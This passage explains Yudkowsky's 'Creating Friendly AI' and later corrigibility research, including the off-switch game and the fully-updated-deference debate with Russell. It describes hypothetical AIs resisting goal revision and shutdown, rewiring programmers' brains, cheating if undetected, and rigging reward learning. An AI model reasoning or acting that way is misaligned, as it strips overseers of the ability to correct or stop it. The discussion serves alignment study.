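In time the AI may collect so much evidence of its own that the programmers' original statement no longer makes any real difference. Yudkowsky says the AI has then absorbed the affirmation, which has become an ordinary belief. He wanted programmers to plan for this from the start by writing affirmations that work as soon as they type them, but that the AI can eventually understand well enough to have thought of them itself.

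The AI also has to learn that what programmers type is not always what they mean. Yudkowsky proposes to teach this with a spelling mistake. The programmer types "You have been Fierndly", then corrects it and explains that a finger slipped. An AI that can follow the explanation learns that the sentence began as an intention and that the programmer made an error in typing it. Later the programmer corrects a factual mistake, and the AI learns that people can also intend the wrong thing because they have misunderstood the world.

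Yudkowsky thought that once the structure was in place, teaching Friendliness would be essentially the same as teaching any other skill. The programmers would choose their lessons, looking for situations in which a concept makes a visible difference. They would order the lessons so that the AI learned what it needed to avoid a disastrous mistake before it became capable of making one. He denied that pouring massive experience into some framework automatically produces general intelligence, and complained that AI had already seen too much of that approach.

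Yudkowsky gave the fullest picture of such a lesson in an imaginary conversation he posted in June 2002, commenting that something like it should almost certainly have been in the original document. A programmer is teaching an AI named Aileen that if its programmers are horrified by what it plans to do, it has probably made a mistake. The programmer explains that this is only a rule of thumb, because selfish programmers might be horrified to learn that they will not be kings of the world, and the AI would be right to disappoint them. Aileen asks why it should lean towards the programmers' side at all. The programmer answers that it can probably recover from the error of going along with mistaken programmers, but not from the error of defying programmers who are right.

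Aileen replies that it can't give the rule enough weight without distorting its own reasoning. The programmer suggests remembering that any statement might be false, but this helps only slightly. A second explanation works: if Aileen can see that the programmers are wrong, it will probably still be able to see this after cooperating for a while. Aileen then concludes on its own that if the programmers start to contradict what they taught it about recognising mistakes, just to get its agreement, they are probably the ones in the wrong.

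It would be strange to call this conversation coding. But Yudkowsky warned that programmers having such a conversation would probably be in a lot of trouble, because an AI able to follow it should have learned these things much earlier. The example is good evidence of how he pictured the relationship between programmer and AI, but a less useful guide to what early lessons would be like.

### Programmers who vouch for themselves

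Yudkowsky insists that programmers be honest because affirmations depend on a low rate of false statements. If one in five statements that programmers call 99% certain turns out to be wrong, the AI will sooner or later read the keystrokes "99%" as meaning 80%. Programmers may be tempted to exaggerate when a matter is important, but this cannot force the AI to take them more seriously. If they are nervous about something, they should just say so, because their nervousness is useful evidence.

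The AI may disagree with a correction. It might note that the correction seems to come from a factual mistake and an evolved human bias, and that it is complying only because it is young and can put things right later. Yudkowsky regards this as a normal part of cooperating with people and tells programmers not to treat it as disobedience. An AI that keeps such notes can hardly be storing the correction as a fixed value.

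Creating Friendly AI acknowledges a problem with treating programmers' statements as evidence, under the heading "An Unfortunate Circularity". The AI believes the programmers because it thinks their statements are a good guide to the truth, and a young AI thinks so because the programmers have told it. The paper does not consider this fatal, since the AI can test how reliable the programmers are. If they give 100 statements a 95% chance of being true and 95 turn out to be true, their claim to be reliable is correct even though it is circular.

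Even so, the circle limits trust. If the AI has some independent reason to doubt the programmers, they can't talk it out of this, because untrustworthy programmers would also say that they were trustworthy. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a mature AI reads about human nature on the internet and decides there is at least a 0.2% chance that its programmers are so biased that they have vastly overstated their confidence in everything. Their affirmations then can't raise its confidence in anything above 99.8%, unless it finds some other reason to trust them. Writing the claims into the source code would not remove this limit, because the AI would eventually realise who wrote the code. If the AI caught the programmers in a deliberate lie, its trust in them could fall much further.

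The AI can also test some of the programmers' statements more easily than others. It can check a statement about the sky by looking, and a statement that curiosity leads to discoveries by being curious and counting them. Early on, it has no comparable way to check whether "X is Friendly" is true. If the programmers were right about the sky and curiosity, the AI has some reason to believe them about right and wrong, but many people who are reliable about facts are unreliable about morals.

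### Is typing "X is Friendly" another way of coding?

In his dispute with the institute in May 2003, Hibbard accepted that its recommendations were about an AI learning its own supergoal, though he thought their loose terms left too much to the programmers. Durant Schoon (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, defended Yudkowsky's approach on the same mailing lists. Schoon preferred an AI that could reason about why its values were the way they were to one with values "carved in stone by a programmer". He thought the first kind would be harder to corrupt, because it could reconstruct its values from what it knew about people and the world.

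Hibbard answered that this sounded good but would not work, because values can only be derived from other values. To decide which values are right, the AI must already have a standard to judge them by, and somebody has to give it that standard. He thought the institute was so afraid of defining the AI's basic values wrongly that it had left them ambiguous.

Hibbard was right that the AI needs a starting point, but so does every learner. His own AIs would start by valuing human happiness and build on that through experience, as a baby's liking for warmth, milk and smiles grows into love for its mother. If that counts as learning, then Yudkowsky's design doesn't count as coding just because it starts with some values. Hibbard also asked for more precise definitions in advance than Yudkowsky did.

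Yudkowsky had conceded part of the complaint a few days earlier. He called his document "confessedly incomplete" and agreed that a theory of Friendly AI is not finished until it specifies how to teach the AI. A finished theory would have to describe everything, including "good" and "valid", in terms of things that physically exist, information that reaches the AI's senses, and computations it knows how to perform. He also thought that a young Friendly AI should not be acting in the real world at all, but that if it had to, it might as well do what the programmer said, perhaps with the right to refuse on humane grounds.

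In the AI's infancy, then, typing and coding would have much the same effect, since a sentence that raises a belief from 10% to 99.90% works almost like an instruction. Critics could cite Yudkowsky's own warning that a system could have goals whose strengths go up or down when certain events occur, and that "calling this quantitative strength a 'probability' doesn't make it one". If typed sentences were the only thing that could ever change the AI's view of Friendliness, "Friendliness" would in practice mean whatever the programmers typed, and typing would be a way of coding values.

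The AI can ask the programmers for the reasons behind their statements, compare their answers and check the facts they rely on. In his answers to common questions, Yudkowsky says that a grown AI would test a belief distorted by the programmers' preconceptions, find it wrong and correct it. He says it would give their morality no more weight than anyone else's. He answers "Absolutely nobody!" to the question of who he is to decide what Friendliness is.

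Yudkowsky also says that a programmer who wants the AI to have a sudden craving for ice cream will achieve no more by putting it in the source code than by typing the suggestion at the keyboard. A mature AI of this kind would treat a line of code as one more piece of evidence about what some programmer thought was a good idea. On that account, coding is a form of teaching, though not a very good one, because a bare line of code comes without reasons.

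Both the ice-cream example and the answers to common questions describe a mature AI. They strongly support the view that most of its moral content would come from instruction and its own later thinking, and a critic who ignores them has misread the design. They are less helpful for understanding how that learning starts. An AI will learn from "X is Friendly" only if it already wants to be Friendly and takes the programmers' word as evidence of what that means. Yudkowsky calls this core the "seed of Friendliness", and the programmers cannot supply it with another statement, because an AI without it would have no reason to act on what it read.

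## Whether the AI could treat its own goals as mistaken

If an AI treats a value its programmers wrote as final, it takes that value to be correct by definition, and nothing it learns later can count against it. An AI that holds a value because of evidence can discover that the evidence was misleading. Whether the AI can find its own values mistaken is therefore a better test of whether early alignment work pictured values as coded rules than whether programmers wrote any code, since both designs require it.

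Yudkowsky wanted an AI that could discover mistakes in its own goals. An ordinary goal system can drop a subgoal that turns out not to produce the expected result, and a seed AI can repair bad source code. Yudkowsky wrote that a Friendly goal system must also overcome its programmers' mistakes about the supergoal. For this he proposed external reference semantics, in which the AI's supergoal consists of hypotheses about Friendliness rather than a definition of it.

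### Four conversations about love

Yudkowsky introduced the idea with four short imaginary conversations. In each, a programmer types "Love thy mommy and daddy", and the AI takes this as an instruction to turn the universe into copies of the programmer.

In the first conversation, the programmer protests and tells the AI to revise its goals. The AI refuses, because with revised goals it would be much less likely to turn the universe into copies of him. It can tell that he meant something else by "love", but its goal doesn't refer to what he meant, so it has no reason to act on it.

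The programmers then add a patch that puts another goal above the existing ones. In the second conversation, the AI concludes that its real supergoal must be the programmer's satisfaction with its goal system. It offers to rewire his brain for maximum satisfaction and to convert galaxies into satisfied brains. He objects that the things he is satisfied with are what matter, and it assures him that he will soon be satisfied about that too. This AI responds to correction, but it treats the programmer's satisfaction as the goal instead of as a sign that its goals are right.

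In the third conversation, the programmers have rebuilt the system around causal validity, so the AI sees its goals as the product of what a sane programmer intended. It reasons that the programmer has probably changed his mind because he learned something, and it agrees to revise its goals, but it has already transformed the Midwest during the conversation.

The fourth AI has better-integrated external reference semantics, some ethical injunctions, and practice at handling its own errors. It still thinks it should probably make copies of the programmer. But it has been wrong about its goals before, and waiting ten seconds would do far less harm than accidentally obliterating the Midwest. It asks him first, learns it was wrong, and strengthens the habits that made it ask.

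The fourth AI understands love no better than the first, but it is safer because it treats its understanding as a guess and checks that guess before acting. The definition is equally bad in all of these conversations, so they fit poorly with the charge that Yudkowsky expected safety to come from a well-written definition.

### Why a certain goal resists correction

Yudkowsky then set out the first AI's reasoning as a small calculation. The AI has three supergoals, G1, G2 and G3, and is certain of all of them. A programmer wants to remove G3. If the AI prevents this, its future self will pursue G1, G2 and G3, which fulfils all three of its current supergoals. If it allows the change, its future self will pursue only G1 and G2, which fulfils two of the three. The AI therefore blocks the change. It needs only the ability to predict what it will do later to reach this conclusion, not a survival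 instinct or resentment.

He allowed for exceptions. An AI that wanted to grow might rationally change its goals if someone threatened to destroy it otherwise, though he added that cheating would be even more rational if the AI thought it could get away with it.

Subgoals don't have this problem. Suppose the AI pursues subgoal S1 because it believes S1 leads to goal G1. Dropping S1 for no reason would be foolish, but the AI can approve in advance a rule to drop S1 if evidence turns up against the link, because it expects such evidence mainly when S1 really is a mistake. Protecting S1 from all revision would make the AI less likely to achieve G1.

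External reference semantics extends this reasoning to supergoals. If G3 is only the AI's best guess about part of Friendliness, and the AI believes that programmers rarely delete a correct goal, then their attempt to remove G3 is evidence that the guess was wrong. The AI now scores the two futures by how well each is likely to serve whatever Friendliness really is, rather than by how many of its current supergoals each fulfils. The future without G3 probably scores higher.

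The AI's willingness to be corrected has to come from this uncertainty about its goals. Yudkowsky rejected the shortcut of adding a higher goal to let the programmers make changes, because he thought it would be adversarial and prone to failure. The second conversation shows one way it could fail.

### The map and the territory

Yudkowsky distinguished three ways an AI that can think about its own thoughts could describe its aim to itself, and he thought only one of them was safe.

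| What the AI takes itself to be pursuing | What follows |
|---|---|
| Whatever its concept of Friendliness currently contains | It can put something easier into the concept and count that as success |
| A fixed description, such as fulfilling requests and not violating anyone's volition | It protects the description from accidental damage, but also from its programmers' improvements |
| Something outside itself, which the description approximates | Editing the description does not move the target, and corrections count as information about the target |

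Researchers call the failure in the top row wireheading, after the idea of stimulating the brain's pleasure centres directly. Yudkowsky illustrates the bottom row with the colour of the sky. A seed AI could easily change "blue" to "green" in its concept of the sky, but the sky would stay blue, and an AI that understood this would see no point in the edit. He wanted a seed AI to regard Friendliness the same way.

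Yudkowsky expected readers to find it mysterious that an AI's concepts could refer to things outside it, because all its thoughts are internal and looking up what a concept refers to seems to produce only another thought. He answered that concepts ordinarily refer outward without any special effort. When the AI thinks about the sky, it is thinking about the sky itself, and it needs a separate thought only to consider its concept of the sky. It only has to keep the two apart and apply different rules to them.

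A young AI can check the sky with a camera but has no similar way to check Friendliness, which weakens the comparison. The AI may sincerely aim at something beyond its programmers' statements, but at first it can learn about it only from those statements.

Yudkowsky also asserted, without arguing for it, that the outside thing exists. *The Specification Trap* (2025) questions the equivalent assumption in later proposals, drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that some human values cannot be measured against each other. If Berlin was right, there may be no true ranking of outcomes for an AI to discover, and being unsure which ranking people have does not amount to doubting that they have one. This is a serious objection to any design that aims at an external target, including this one, but it disputes the assumption that values are out there to find, which is nearly the opposite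 of assuming that programmers will code them.

### When asking is worth the trouble

Suppose a possible future has a 90% chance of meeting the AI's current description of Friendliness, and the description itself has a 90% chance of being correct. Yudkowsky multiplies the two and gives the future a 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% chance of being Friendly. (Strictly, this is the chance that the future meets a correct description. It leaves out futures that turn out well by luck even though the description was wrong.)

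In most decisions the second 90% makes no difference, because the same doubt applies to both plans. A rival plan with an 80% chance of meeting the description falls to 72%, but the better plan still ranks higher. Yudkowsky says that the uncertainty cancels out.

The remaining 10% of doubt stops cancelling out when an action affects what the AI will be able to learn. Cutting itself off from its programmers would leave that doubt unresolved for good, while keeping them available would give a wiser future AI the chance to resolve it. The AI can see this without knowing anything about what the missing part of Friendliness is.

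Yudkowsky describes two ways an AI could conclude that it should ask its programmers about Friendliness. A clever AI can reason in general terms that asking them is a good way to learn about Friendliness, whatever Friendliness turns out to be. A simpler AI can consider each possibility in turn. If Friendliness is X, the AI has a 90% chance of choosing X if it asks and a 50% chance if it doesn't. The same odds apply to choosing Y if Friendliness is Y. Asking therefore raises its chance of being right by 40 percentage points in either case, so it should ask unless the harm from the delay outweighs that gain.

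Yudkowsky immediately qualified the numbers, because attaching a single 90% to a whole description struck him as too much like classical AI. He expected a more mature system to be very confident in some parts of its description and less confident in others, and to know of large areas where it had no answer yet. He wanted it to discover Friendliness as it would any other complicated fact.

### Probabilities that are only weights

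A design could formally follow all this and still fail. Yudkowsky listed what a programmer would need to build only "probabilistic supergoals". Each supergoal has a probability, which affects the desirability of subgoals. Events sometimes adjust these probabilities, and the system can imagine futures in which they have changed. He warned that unless the programmer defined this system very carefully, its supergoals would probably be "mere proxies" for whatever events or signals adjusted them. Those signals would then be correct by definition, and the AI would rewire the programmer's brain, as in the second conversation.

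Yudkowsky warned that calling a goal's strength a probability doesn't make it one. The number is a probability only if the AI treats it as an estimate of how likely the goal is to be correct.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) made this warning precise in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. They studied agents that learn their reward function, the formula that scores outcomes for them, while acting to increase their score. Their main example is a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Banking offers an easy 10 points and medicine only 1. If the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor", the child can choose a career by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process riggable and say that it isn't really learning. If both parents would give the same answer, asking either of them only reveals what was already settled.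 They call a process uninfluenceable when the right reward function depends on the environment and the agent's actions cannot change it, and they describe this kind of learning as similar to Bayesian updating.

They also found a problem between these cases. Suppose an agent is about to play chess, and a coin toss will decide whether it plays white and scores for a white win, or plays black and scores for a black win. Before the toss, it can swap the scoring rules but not the sides, so that it scores when its own side loses. Each rule still has a 50% chance after the swap, but the agent will make the swap anyway because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

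Armstrong and colleagues' condition is close to what Yudkowsky asked for in the bottom row of his table. The target must stay the same whatever the AI does to its own concept or to the people it consults. In 2001 he could describe the behaviour he wanted but had no mathematical test for it. By his own account, programmers could therefore follow his recipe, call the numbers probabilities, and still end up with a fixed goal that nobody intended.

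### When the AI knows what you will say

Near the end of *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky asks whether external reference semantics would be enough if an AI suddenly became superintelligent, and he answers "Not really".

In this scheme, the AI listens to its programmers because their statements give it information. A superintelligence might understand people well enough to predict everything its programmers would say, or at least to assign the correct probability to each possible sentence. Their actual statements would then give it almost no new information. *Creating Friendly AI* calls this point the Bayesian Boundary.

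Yudkowsky did not think the AI would necessarily ignore its programmers once they could no longer change it from outside. If they would have given an instruction for valid reasons, the AI could follow it without waiting to hear it. But this only helps if the AI already interprets their statements properly. If the flaw is in how it turns statements into goals, knowing every possible statement won't reveal it. Yudkowsky thought an AI with this scheme alone might happen to acquire the missing structure, but that nobody should rely on this. Programmers had to add the structure while they could still change the AI.

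### Assistance games and the off switch

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and his colleagues later developed a similar idea called an assistance game. In this game, a person and an AI share a payoff, but only the person knows what it is, so the AI has to learn it from the person's behaviour.

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including Dragan and Russell, used this framework to study whether an AI would let someone switch it off. They do not cite *Creating Friendly AI*, but they start from the same observation about uncertainty. An agent that can learn nothing more about its goals may as well average over the possibilities and act on the result. Its uncertainty affects its behaviour only when it can learn more, as it can when a person reaches for the off switch.

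In their game, the AI can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the person decide. If the person is perfectly rational, letting her decide is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the AI thinks the plan could be either good or bad for her. A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. A good plan is worth 10, a bad plan is worth −10, and switching off is worth 0.

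| AI's confidence that the plan is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Value of deferring to a judge who is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |

At 60% confidence, the AI does better by deferring even to a fallible judge. At 99%, it would still defer to a perfect judge but not to the fallible one, because her mistakes would now do more harm than its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not give the child an off switch.

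The person's choice also has to carry information. If she pressed the switch at random, the AI would generally do better to ignore her and pick the option that looked best. Yudkowsky's AI likewise defers to its programmers only because it believes they know something about Friendliness.

### Fully updated deference

Yudkowsky's own institute, MIRI, became one of the main critics of this approach. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains its objection and includes an exchange between Yudkowsky and Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley.

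In the post's example, an AI thinks people may want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer screams and lunges for the off switch. That rules out blue paperclips and leaves two theories. If the AI picks one, it has a 50% chance of being right, and if it makes a mixture, it gets half the possible value for certain. Letting the programmer switch it off is better than either if people then achieve more than half the possible value by the AI's own standard. With a million theories left instead of two, people would need to achieve only a tiny fraction of that value for switching off to be the better choice.

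MIRI objects that the AI could instead refuse to be switched off, study people until it has learned everything useful about their preferences, and then act on the result. Once it has fully updated, it has no further reason to defer, and because it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist now. In the post's darkest version, the AI wants paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The humans argue that it should let them switch it off, because they would fill the universe with good things, probably including a lot of that colour. The AI asks which colour that is, and kills them when they say red.

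Russell thought this was a misunderstanding of the proposal. An AI could become certain of something so terrible only if its builders had given it starting beliefs that ruled out every human preference except one for office supplies. If the starting beliefs excluded people's true preferences but included preferences 0.1% different from them, people would still get at least 99.9% of the achievable value, which is probably far more than they could manage alone. He also pointed out that continuing to observe is itself a plan, so the AI would have reason to ask permission for that too, unless it knew for certain how people would respond to the plan or that the plan was harmless.

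Yudkowsky replied that an AI stops asking once it no longer expects further evidence to be worth gathering, even if it is still uncertain. He believed that any learning rule anyone knew how to state would by then have led the AI to values far from human ones. A perfect rule would produce an AI that did what people wanted, but even that AI would not let them edit the rule.

Yudkowsky had conceded most of this in 2001. The Bayesian Boundary is the point at which the programmers' statements stop giving the AI new information, and fully updated deference describes what an AI with the wrong learning rule would do at that point. His view changed mainly on the remedy. In 2001 he thought that further structure could get the AI safely past that point, but by 2022 he thought that nobody knew how to write that structure.

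The post suggests that the two men's real disagreement was about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct. Research since the off-switch paper gives Yudkowsky some support. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), which MIRI funded, the AI must choose between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on a fact about the person's preferences. One time in ten, a programmer has made a sign error, and the AI believes that the bad outcome is worth 54. The AI is still uncertain about the person's preferences and still listens to her, but the risky action looks better to it whatever she wants, so nothing she says can stop it. The error leads to the bad outcome in 5% of cases, for an average loss of 2.5 across all cases, which is more than anyone could gain from the game.

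Carey found that a hard-wired shutdown command would solve the problem, as long as the AI couldn't avoid the states in which the command worked. He argued that programmers could verify one small component more easily than all of an AI's starting beliefs. Russell could fairly answer that the faulty AI had ruled out the truth, which is the mistake he warned against. But Carey argued that builders will make such mistakes, because no machine can reason over every possible set of values and builders will have to approximate.

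Even an AI that hasn't ruled out the truth can be hard to correct. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a robot helping a person build one of two block shapes. The robot assumes that the person chooses each move only to get the building done. One informative move can raise its belief in the right shape from *b* to at most 2*b*/(1 + *b*). If it starts at 30%, it gets no further than 46% and builds the wrong shape, whatever the person does. The robot does better if it assumes that the person may choose a move to tell it something. Yudkowsky's AI starts with this advantage, because it reads its programmers' sentences as deliberate attempts to inform it.

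Other researchers have concluded that uncertainty is necessary but not enough. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) proved that an AI will stay under a fallible person's supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what she wants. But they give her instruction to shut down absolute priority, so no amount of success at other tasks can outweigh disobeying it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also has separate measures of value for deference and for keeping the off switch working. In these designs, people write in a rule about obedience, but the AI still learns most of what people want.

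MIRI had also objected that nobody knew how to build assistance games with deep learning. That objection has weakened because *AssistanceZero* (2025) scaled them to a Minecraft-like world with about 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals. But the worry about a wrong learning rule applies even if assistance games are practical.

Russell and Yudkowsky were closer than their argument suggests on whether anyone pictured values as code. Russell compared learning human preferences to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number, where writing down a method and proving that it works is real progress, even though the method is not the answer. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning all human preferences would almost certainly be much simpler than the preferences themselves. They disagreed about whether anyone could write the rule correctly and what would happen if it were wrong.

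*Creating Friendly AI* (2001) already allows for an AI's goals to be mistaken. Under external reference semantics, the programmers tell the AI that there is something for its goals to be right or wrong about, and that they know more about it than the AI does. They don't simply tell it that honesty is good or that suffering is bad. A critic can object that these instructions are themselves code, which the AI has no way to doubt. Yudkowsky agreed that this was a real gap, and wrote that to notice a flaw in its own structure, an AI would need "not just probabilistic goal content, but a probabilistic goal *system*".

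## Whether the AI could correct its designers

An AI that treats its goals as guesses can accept corrections from its programmers, but this only helps if the programmers are right. They may be prejudiced without knowing it, or may have lied or built the whole goal system on a bad plan. Yudkowsky added two layers to the design for these cases. One gives the AI the reasons behind its programmers' moral views, so that it can correct those views. The other lets it regard its own architecture as a possible mistake. These layers conflict more than any other part of the document with the charge that values were to be coded, but they are also the least developed part.

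### When the programmers have lied

The AI can cope fairly easily with its programmers' honest mistakes. If they were wrong about one question, their advice on how to spot errors may still be sound, and the AI can use it to find the mistake. The AI can also tolerate never trusting them more than 99.8%. Yudkowsky hoped that such an AI would put the chance that it was itself deluded at more than 2%, in which case it would still do better to work with the programmers than to act alone.

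A lie does more damage because a single motive may have shaped everything the programmers said. An AI that knows anything about people will expect liars to have also tampered with the methods for detecting lies, "right down to the last line of source code". It will be most suspicious of their claim to be trustworthy. If the programmers lied about something basic to the goal system and told more lies to protect it, nearly everything they taught the AI could become worthless at once.

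Yudkowsky calls this a philosophical crisis. It resembles a catastrophic failure of Friendliness, except that the AI is right, and a sensible person who checked its reasoning would find no error. The outcome depends on whether the AI has learned anything about Friendliness that does not rely on what the liars told it. In a footnote, he suggests that *Creating Friendly AI* might provide such knowledge. If the institute had no part in the fiasco, the AI could decide that errors in the document were fairly independent of errors in its own programming.

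One of his remedies was to have the AI practice in what he called wisdom tournaments. The AI imagines a less developed version of itself facing a crisis and asks whether that version would have overcome it. For example, it might ask what it would have done if it had discovered a bad goal while it still believed its goals were correct by definition. To answer well, it needs some understanding of morality beyond a record of what the programmers typed.

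### Vehicle 4,145

The AI begins to gain some independence as soon as it can guess what its programmers would say. Yudkowsky illustrates this with an AI that controls a city's traffic and has a supergoal called "Travelness". The programmers tell it that getting vehicle 4,383 to its destination at 40 miles per hour is Travelly, then say the same of vehicle 4,384 and thousands of others, but they never state a general rule. When vehicle 4,145 turns up, a falling refrigerator hits all the programmers before they can type anything.

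The AI can guess in several ways. It can predict that the programmers would have typed 40. If it assumes that Travelness does not change when somebody types, this prediction is evidence about what is Travelly now. It can also look for the simplest description that fits thousands of similar instructions. Or it can reason about the programmers, who presumably had a general rule in mind and derived the separate statements from it.

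The AI can act on even a very weak guess. Suppose it sees a 10% chance that Travelness is stable over time and a 10% chance that the programmers would have said 40, which multiply to 1%. If nothing counts against moving the vehicle, the AI will move it, though it will consider the move only a hundredth as desirable as usual. A programmer could even type, with a stated confidence of 0.001%, that vehicle 4,145 should go at 39, and the AI would still think 40 more likely.

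Yudkowsky uses "convergence" to mean that a system reaches the same answer from different starting points. He stresses that the amount here is tiny, but he thinks it would be hard to prevent. The AI would have no expectations only if it took Travelness to be whatever the programmers say, at the instant they say it. That is also the definition under which typing a value would amount to coding it. An AI that treats statements as evidence will generalise from them unless someone makes a special effort to stop it.

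### Shapers

People's moral views have complicated causes, unlike a speed of 40 miles per hour, which is a simple pattern. To show some of these causes, Yudkowsky imagines someone proposing that the AI give half weight to requests from people whose surnames end in "p". Most people would reject this immediately because they can see no reason for it. The proposer then says that living among these "Pfolk" as equals would cause her mental anguish, and her opponents answer that all people are morally equal. She replies that Pfolk are responsible for 90% of all mime performances and deserve what they get.

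The immediate rejection comes from how people think about causes, since they expect a moral rule to have a reason much as they expect a physical event to have a cause. The later answer comes from an explicit belief in moral equality. Even the remark about mime relies on a principle that the other side holds, which is that anyone who wants to treat a person exceptionally must point to something exceptional about that person. Yudkowsky calls the pressure to justify such exceptions moral symmetry. The remark also makes a factual claim that can be checked.

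A shaper is any belief or tendency of this kind that causes someone to hold the moral views they hold. Shapers can also support or undermine one another. Ideas that spread by appealing to hatred and fear have helped to form human morality, for instance, but most people who notice this will want to correct for it. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to learn this whole network of causes because each addition to what it knows lets it find a further kind of mistake:

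| What the AI can work with | A mistake it can find |
|---|---|
| Its goals | A step that does not lead to the goal |
| Its goals and the reasons programmers give for them | A principle that does not follow from the reason given |
| Its goals and a way to discover reasons that nobody gave | A moral judgement that rests on an unspoken factual error |

In the last case, a programmer tells the AI that something is moral. The AI works out that her view comes from a sound shaper combined with a false belief. It keeps the shaper, corrects the belief, and draws the conclusion she should have drawn. If a programmer told it to discount the Pfolk because she sincerely believed the figure about mime, the AI could keep her principle of moral symmetry, look up the facts and count the Pfolk in full. It would then have reached a conclusion that no one had typed in and that contradicted the programmer's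 instruction.

Shapers explain why the AI has the goals it has, but they are not higher goals. An AI that treated the shaper of moral symmetry as a goal might try to rearrange the world, or people's brains, to make them more symmetrical. Yudkowsky calls this a non sequitur, because when the AI acts, it tries to fulfil its goals, and moral symmetry is not one of them.

### Judgements without known reasons

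People often cannot say why they think something is wrong. For such cases Yudkowsky proposed the anchor, a moral judgement that programmers give the AI while telling it that they don't fully know the reasons and that it should look for them. With an ordinary programmer affirmation, by contrast, the programmers ask the AI to trust them until they explain their reasons.

Suppose a programmer tells the AI that some action is undesirable and supports this with a bad argument, which the AI eventually sees through. Without an anchor, the AI might drop the judgement as well, but an anchored AI allows that there may be a good reason nobody has managed to state, and looks for it. It is looking for a physical fact about what was going on in the programmer's mind when she made the judgement. A young AI would have to ask her probing questions, while a superintelligence could in theory scan her brain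 without harming it.

Anchors would be an easy way to bring hard-coded rules back in. A worried programmer might enter "Don't kill humans" as an anchor with maximum certainty and strength. Yudkowsky advises against this, partly because it is dishonest. The programmer isn't unsure why killing is wrong and is only trying to make the rule stick. It also wouldn't work, because if nervous programmers fill the AI with anchors, it will correctly deduce that they all come from nervousness. Any independent reason to think the nervousness is misplaced will then weaken all of them at once.

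The greater difficulty is that the AI might surpass its programmers before it could correct what they had taught it. Yudkowsky regarded moral philosophy as one of the most sophisticated subjects there is, and he thought a young AI's moral predictions were more likely to be useless, or right only by coincidence, than reliable. He admitted that what it knew about shapers might still be basically useless when a very fast takeoff first became possible. He proposed giving it the outline early and, if necessary, asking it to stop improving itself while the programmers caught up. He wrote that he would be "dreadfully, dreadfully nervous" during such a pause.

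### A bad design as a typing error

Shapers help the AI correct mistakes in what its programmers told it. They don't help if the mistake is in the goal system or in the idea of shapers, because the AI would be relying on the flawed part of its design to find the flaw. Yudkowsky proposed causal validity semantics for these cases. Under this approach, the AI sees its entire design as the product of fallible human intentions and repairs the places where the design departs from those intentions.

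Yudkowsky explains it with a typing error. An AI sets out to type "friendly", but after it types "f" and "r", an unplanned "q" appears on the screen. The AI might briefly check whether "frqendly" is an improvement. Unless it finds a specific reason to think so, it deletes the "q" and carries on with "i". He calls whatever put the "q" there an extraneous cause.

A typo in the code is also an extraneous cause, and so is radiation that flips a bit in the AI's memory. Yudkowsky extends the idea to design. If a programmer builds a goal system exactly as planned, but it does not produce the behaviour she pictured, something has gone wrong between her intention and the AI's actions, as it did with the "q".

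To find such faults, the AI has to understand its own history. Its present state came from an earlier state, which came from the programmers' keystrokes. Their decisions and personal philosophies determined what they typed, and these came from human nature and the ideas they grew up with, which trace back to evolution and eventually the Big Bang. The AI can look for where an error entered this history and repair what followed from it.

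The programmers might conclude that Friendliness was the wrong supergoal, or even that they should never have given the AI causal validity semantics. Ideally the AI would then agree and rewrite itself as they should have written it. Where they left no guidance, it would make the decision they would have made, or the one that wiser versions of them would ask for. An AI like this has no reason to protect any line of code, including the lines that make it correctable, merely because its programmers wrote it.

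### A rule with no stopping point

The AI tells proper causes from extraneous ones using what Yudkowsky calls the rule of derivative validity: "Effects cannot have greater validity than their causes." He meant it partly as a defence in the crisis of trust. Suppose the AI comes to suspect that humans were so fundamentally wrong about its purpose that it should find another on its own. The AI is itself a product of human thinking, so if human philosophy is entirely worthless, then so is everything the AI built from it, including any replacement purpose it might come up with. Anyone who wants a source of morality outside humanity has to explain where it comes from.

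The rule has no stopping point, because it applies to the cause of each cause. Nothing on Earth had valid goals before life began, but people have them now. At some point, then, a cause without validity must have had a valid effect, which the rule forbids. An AI that followed the rule consistently would have to conclude that nothing is worth doing.

Objective morality would solve this problem, if it exists. Yudkowsky used the term for moral truths that could be proved without assuming any others, so that even a mind with no goals would be led to them. He wrote that people want a meaning of life "that can be explained to a rock". For a year or two, he had himself relied on the possibility that such truths exist. By 2001 he thought that they might or might not exist, and that a Friendly AI should be able to handle either case.

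He argued that if there is no objective morality, the rule defeats itself, because removing every reason to want anything also removes the reason to apply the rule. The AI therefore has to make an exception somewhere, though he admitted he was "still slightly shaky on this part".

Smigrodzki (2002) raised this point in *Understanding CFAI*, a long set of questions about the document that he sent to a mailing list. Yudkowsky replied that the exception would probably fall somewhere around the evolution of altruism, and that he would locate it by asking whether evolution had acted as a puppeteer or a conduit. Evolution is a puppeteer when a person feels entitled to something, because the feeling serves evolution's ends, but in mathematics it is only a conduit for something that would be true anyway. He thought the rule of derivative validity was more like mathematics.

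Yudkowsky relied on what he called renormalization to keep the AI as a whole stable. In renormalization, the AI uses all of its philosophy to judge each part, along with the history that produced it. This is circular, since the AI is judging its principles by its principles, but he distinguished it from circular logic in which a claim justifies itself. If someone slipped in an arbitrary rule about surnames, the AI would find nothing deeper to support it and would remove it. The deep principles would have to pass the same examination.

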